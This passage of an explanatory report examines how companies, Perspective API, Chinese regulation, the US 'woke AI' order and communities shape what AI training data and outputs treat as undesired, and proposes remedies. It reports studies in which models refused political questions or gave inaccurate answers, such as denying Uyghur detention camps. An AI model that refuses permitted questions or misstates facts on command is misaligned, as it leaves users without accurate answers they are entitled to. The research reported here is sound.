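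An edit to a Wikipedia article is more likely to reach people when a chatbot looks up the article than through pretraining. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found roughly 25 million citations of Wikipedia in AI systems' answers, compared with 356,000 of Grokipedia. On contested subjects, an article's first sentence may therefore affect more answers than the article's use in pretraining does.

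## Who decides what counts as undesired?

Companies mostly decide what their models read and write. They take many of their definitions of undesired text from the people who build classifiers. Governments add their own rules, and China's go furthest. A few open projects let speakers of a language choose its training text, but none of these projects produced a leading model. People whose pages a filter removes will probably never hear about it, and they have almost nowhere to complain.

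### Companies

A company can restrict its own model however it likes, within the law. It normally publishes a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with the model, such as harass people. The policy reveals little about how the model was trained. If it forbids erotica, the developer may have deleted erotica before pretraining, or may have kept it and trained the model to decline requests for it. Companies mostly keep their filters secret and have become less open about them over time.

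Customers can complain or switch to a competitor when a model refuses a request, but companies have little reason to look for pages they deleted from the training data by mistake. A website's owner can tell crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, but has no comparable way to ask for inclusion.

### Perspective's definition of toxicity

Several of the largest companies used the same classifier, Perspective API. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's engineering manager Lucy Vasserman said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to test their models' output and reduce harmful training data. Jigsaw had built it to help newspapers and forums moderate comments. Jigsaw could not make anyone adopt its definition of toxicity, but Perspective API was free, fast and easy to use.

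Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen were critiques. Of the rest, 83 tested it as a detector, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion and 29 used it to filter training data.

Jigsaw was more open than most companies. It published documentation and some of its own bias tests, including one in which "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Vasserman said the team had responded by adding harmless examples containing words such as "gay" and "Muslim". But Jigsaw never documented who the annotators were. Its public definition required a toxic comment to be both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions let annotators mark a comment that met either condition. The program also scored only the first 501 characters of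 a text, so a developer who submitted a whole web page got a score for its opening lines.

Jigsaw retrained the classifier without giving researchers version numbers to cite. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark, though the models had not changed.

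The new scores may have been better, and Hartmann and colleagues accept that a classifier needs updates to recognize new slurs. Comparisons within one experiment are still sound if the researchers scored everything with the same version. But a toxicity figure from a 2020 paper isn't comparable with one from 2023, and after the shutdown nobody will be able to rescore the older texts.

Hartmann and colleagues' other main complaint is circular evaluation. Researchers used Perspective's scores to label training examples, trained models or classifiers on those labels, then used Perspective to evaluate the results. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes would score well for repeating them. The survey doesn't show how common this was, because it puts each paper in only one category, even if the paper used Perspective for both filtering and evaluation.

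They also argue that filtering with Perspective leaves models worse at understanding Black and LGBTQ communities. Perspective's over-flagging is well documented, but the effect of this filtering on models is not. They cite Xu and colleagues, who detoxified GPT-2 after pretraining rather than filtering its pretraining text.

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that there is less demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced, and offers no help with switching to another. Researchers whose work had relied on Perspective for a decade had no say in the decision. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that others can at least compare new classifiers with Perspective. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines.

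Perspective's definition of toxicity will remain in use after the service ends, because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Developers who use OpenAI's free moderation classifier could come to depend on OpenAI's definition in the same way, since OpenAI can change the model without changing the name developers use to call it. With Llama Guard, developers can write their own definition of harm into the prompt, which makes the definition easier to change but lets whoever writes the prompt decide what counts as harm.

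### China's rules

In China, the state helps decide by law what a model learns. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have applied since 15 August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony. It prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. It also prohibits obscenity and ethnic hatred, and requires providers to prevent discrimination by sex, race and faith, including when they select training data.

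The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in effect since 1 November 2025, makes these principles specific by listing 31 risks, 29 of which define "illegal and unhealthy" information.

| What the developer checks | Standard |
|---|---|
| A source of training text | Reject it if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered training text | At least 96% passes when people check 4,000 items or more |
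| Keyword list | At least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly |
| The model's own output | At least 90% of a sample has none of the 31 risks |
| Refusals | At least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should not |

The standard requires developers to filter all training data. The keyword list must include at least 200 keywords for each of eight political and criminal risks and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums account for 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords, so developers choose how to distribute the rest.

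Under the standard, the questions a model should not refuse cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a developer can't comply by making the model refuse everything about China. The standard also calls for answers that fit "mainstream perception", which probably encourages developers to teach the official account of a disputed event.

This is formally a recommended standard, but its stated purposes include supporting the registration that many services must complete before launch. According to CEIAS, a think tank, 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025. Companies including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard.

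Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September that, under continuing enforcement, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training text and output. Xinhua, a state news agency, was repeating the regulator's account.

The main rules are public, but much of how they are applied is not. Providers must explain their training data and labelling rules to inspectors, who have to keep trade secrets confidential. A separate standard covers training data. According to *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the draft by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the standard treats criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety risk. CSET had not found a public copy of the final text. Users can complain to the provider or the regulator about a service that breaks the rules, but the Interim Measures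 provide no specific way for a writer to object that a filter removed too much.

### What Chinese models leave out

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, asking each question 100 times. They took the subjects from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually.

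When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five non-Chinese models refused between 0% and 2.8%. DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

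The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general differences in skill or caution can't fully explain it. The ChatGLM version, which refused least, also dated from before the Interim Measures took effect. Pan and Xu still don't claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals, because Chinese models differ from foreign ones in many other ways.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) later changed only the setting of requests for help with political activities. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse if the activity took place in China than if it took place in a foreign or fictional country. The models also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. This resembles Chinese censorship of social media, which has often tolerated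 criticism but suppressed posts that could bring people onto the streets.

None of this shows whether developers removed the facts from the training text or taught the models to withhold them. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, compared languages and found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The model had evidently learned other accounts of at least some of these subjects, so removal can't be the whole explanation.

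Evidence on whether other developers can undo the restrictions is mixed. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A model that other developers had trained on its outputs acknowledged the camps, but it may have learned about them from other sources. *Guided Intelligence*, a report on the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's website, found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove official narratives.

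Chinese models also differ from one another, and models from other countries avoid politics too. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested nineteen models, Chinese and Western, with 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten showed little sign of treating these claims differently from other political subjects. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the requests involving these claims but 70% of the ordinary political ones. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, often refused to answer questions about politicians when asked in Russian.

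China's rules for publishers can also affect models that no Chinese regulator oversees. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Censors have removed a lot of criticism from the Chinese-language web, while state media remain easy to collect, so even a developer who filters nothing will train on text shaped by censorship.

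### The US order against "woke AI"

The US government uses its position as a customer to influence what counts as undesired. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies affecting AI. Its definition of DEI includes building concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias into models.

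In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to put two principles into every new contract for a language model. "Truth-seeking" means the model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

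That last exception makes the rule partly about disclosure, since a developer could presumably still give the model a contested instruction if users could read it.

At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for its usage policy, documentation such as a model card, user guidance, and a way to report bad answers. They can also ask which kinds of output its filters block, how it tested for bias, and whether it changed the model to comply with another government's rules. OMB doesn't require vendors to remove anything from pretraining text, and it tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Changing a model's standing instructions would cost a vendor much less than pretraining a new model, so vendors will probably comply mostly at the output stage.

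Agencies have been writing these principles into their own procedures. The Department of Energy (2026) did so in May. In August, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir criticised a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. They objected to the unbiased AI principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source models (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA accepted some of the public comments and issued the clause on 1 October, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon followed with its own guidance later that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

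A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. Federal employees can report answers they consider biased, and companies and the public could comment on the GSA's clause. OMB's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

The Brennan Center (2025), a liberal legal institute, argues that the order will promote censorship and make AI less reliable. The order is much narrower than China's rules, since a company can ignore it if it gives up federal sales. But companies tend to sell similar models to everyone, so a company that makes its model avoid the concept of systemic racism to keep a federal contract might do the same for other customers. A government that disapproves of a concept also isn't in a good position to judge whether a model is neutral about it.

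### Communities

More than 1,000 researchers joined BigScience, the project that built the language model BLOOM in 2022 and was coordinated by the company Hugging Face. Participants gathered text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and suggested sources in languages they knew. About 38% of the text came from OSCAR, the collection drawn from Common Crawl, and fluent speakers helped set the filters' cut-offs for each language. The team wanted to keep text that people wrote for other people, whatever its grammar or opinions, but still filtered out pages with too many pornographic words.

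BigScience published its methods and a tool for searching the training text, so anyone can check what the project included, which isn't possible with GPT-6 Astra. But BigScience's participants were mostly researchers with time to volunteer, and the training text contained only tiny amounts of several African languages. A fluent speaker also can't represent everyone who uses a language.

Some communities want the power to refuse uses of their data. Supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty argue that a people should control data that comes from it or describes it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of recorded speech from volunteers to build its own speech recognition system. It shares data only for projects that benefit Māori, under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship.

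Bender and colleagues want developers to seek out communities that write little online, and data sovereignty would let those communities refuse to share their data. Refusing may leave commercial models worse at a community's language, but the community may accept that, particularly if it is building its own tools.

These claims are hard to enforce once text is on the open web, because a company can ignore a licence or never disclose its sources. People within a community also disagree. Elders may ask developers to leave out writing about sex, for example, while young people may want it included.

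### Three pages under four sets of rules

Three pages serve as examples: a history of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, which China's government denies were a massacre; an argument that American institutions are systemically racist; and a clinic's guide to sex education. No company publishes its full training filter, so the first row below uses the categories of OpenAI's public moderation classifier.

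| | Tiananmen history | Systemic racism | Sex education |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's categories | May score high for violence | Probably passes | Should pass |
| Chinese rules | Almost certainly removed | Probably kept | Probably kept |
| US purchasing rules | May stay in training text | May stay, but the model shouldn't adopt the view unprompted | May stay in training text |
| C4 blocklist | Kept, unless it contains a listed word such as "rape" | Kept, unless it quotes a listed slur | Removed, because "sex" is listed |

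Only the blocklist results follow directly from the list. The others are inferences from the written rules, and a real classifier could make mistakes on any of these pages. OpenAI's violence category covers descriptions of death and injury, so a developer who sets a low threshold might filter out the Tiananmen page. Its sexual content category excludes sex education.

China's published rules don't mention 1989, but the page could fall under their bans on harming the nation's image or undermining social stability, and the tests of Chinese models support that reading. The systemic racism page describes discrimination but isn't itself discriminatory, and it criticises the United States. A similar page about China's treatment of Uyghurs would probably be filtered out.

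The 5% rule could also remove pages that nobody objects to. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 pages on a human rights group's website break Chinese rules. That is 6%, so if the sample reflects the whole site, the developer must reject all 1,000 pages, including any on sex education. If a newspaper's site has the same 60 pages among 10,000, the share is 0.6%, so the developer can use the site and filter out just those 60.

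Under the US rules, the essay on systemic racism could stay in the training text, and the model could summarise its argument for a user who asked. It is less clear how the model should answer a federal employee who asks why Black Americans have less wealth on average. Many social scientists would mention systemic racism. A vendor could defend including it as truth-seeking, while an official might call it ideology. A cautious vendor may train the model to attribute the idea to scholars or leave it out, and OMB's definitions don't settle which answer would be right.

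### Proposed remedies

Developers could publish their filters. Google published the code for building C4, so outside researchers could make a version without the blocklist and see what it had removed. The usual objection is that people will evade a filter they can read. This is a good reason to keep some details of a guardrail secret, because attackers can try one prompt after another. The objection is weaker for a list of slurs or a toxicity threshold used to filter pretraining data, although spammers might use some of the details.

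Publication alone doesn't oblige anyone to fix a mistake. The C4 blocklist has been public for years, and the collection filtered with it is still in use. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want auditors who are independent of a tool's maintainers, and a public record of what the maintainers changed in response. They also want numbered versions, and funding from several institutions so that one company can't end the service. Dynabench, a platform for testing models that began at Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022, is a precedent. Hartmann and colleagues haven't estimated what a successor to Perspective would cost.

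Stranisci and colleagues want developers to report removal rates for different groups. Raw rates would mislead, since one group's name may appear in more pornography than another's. A developer should instead measure how many harmless texts about each group the filter removes, though someone would still have to decide which texts are harmless. This needn't be expensive. If the filter wrongly removes 3% of the harmless texts about one group and 6% of those about another, a sample of about 750 per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

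Many researchers want members of the affected groups among the annotators. Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests that annotators who don't recognise a dialect mistake it for abuse, and its speakers would make that mistake less often. But even when a developer recruits these annotators, averaging everyone's ratings can hide their judgements. Suppose 100 people rate a coded insult, and 10 of them belong to the group it targets. If 8 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90 call it hateful, only 17% of all the raters do, and a filter that follows the majority will keep the insult.

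Hartmann and colleagues would report such disagreements instead of averaging them. But someone must still choose whose view counts when the developer sets the threshold. Members of a group also disagree with each other, as the native speakers of African American English did about stereotypes. Publishing details about annotators could expose them to harassment, and the work itself requires people to read abuse aimed at them.

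Users could make some of these choices themselves. Jigsaw built an experimental browser extension that lets people choose how much toxicity they see in comments. A chatbot could offer a similar setting, so a novelist could allow insults that a primary school would block. This would work well for text that affects only its reader, but it wouldn't protect people the user wants to harass. Companies would still choose the default, which many users would never change.

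A setting also can't restore a page the developer deleted before pretraining. Developers who want users to decide about sex education or political argument must keep that text in the training data and limit it afterwards.
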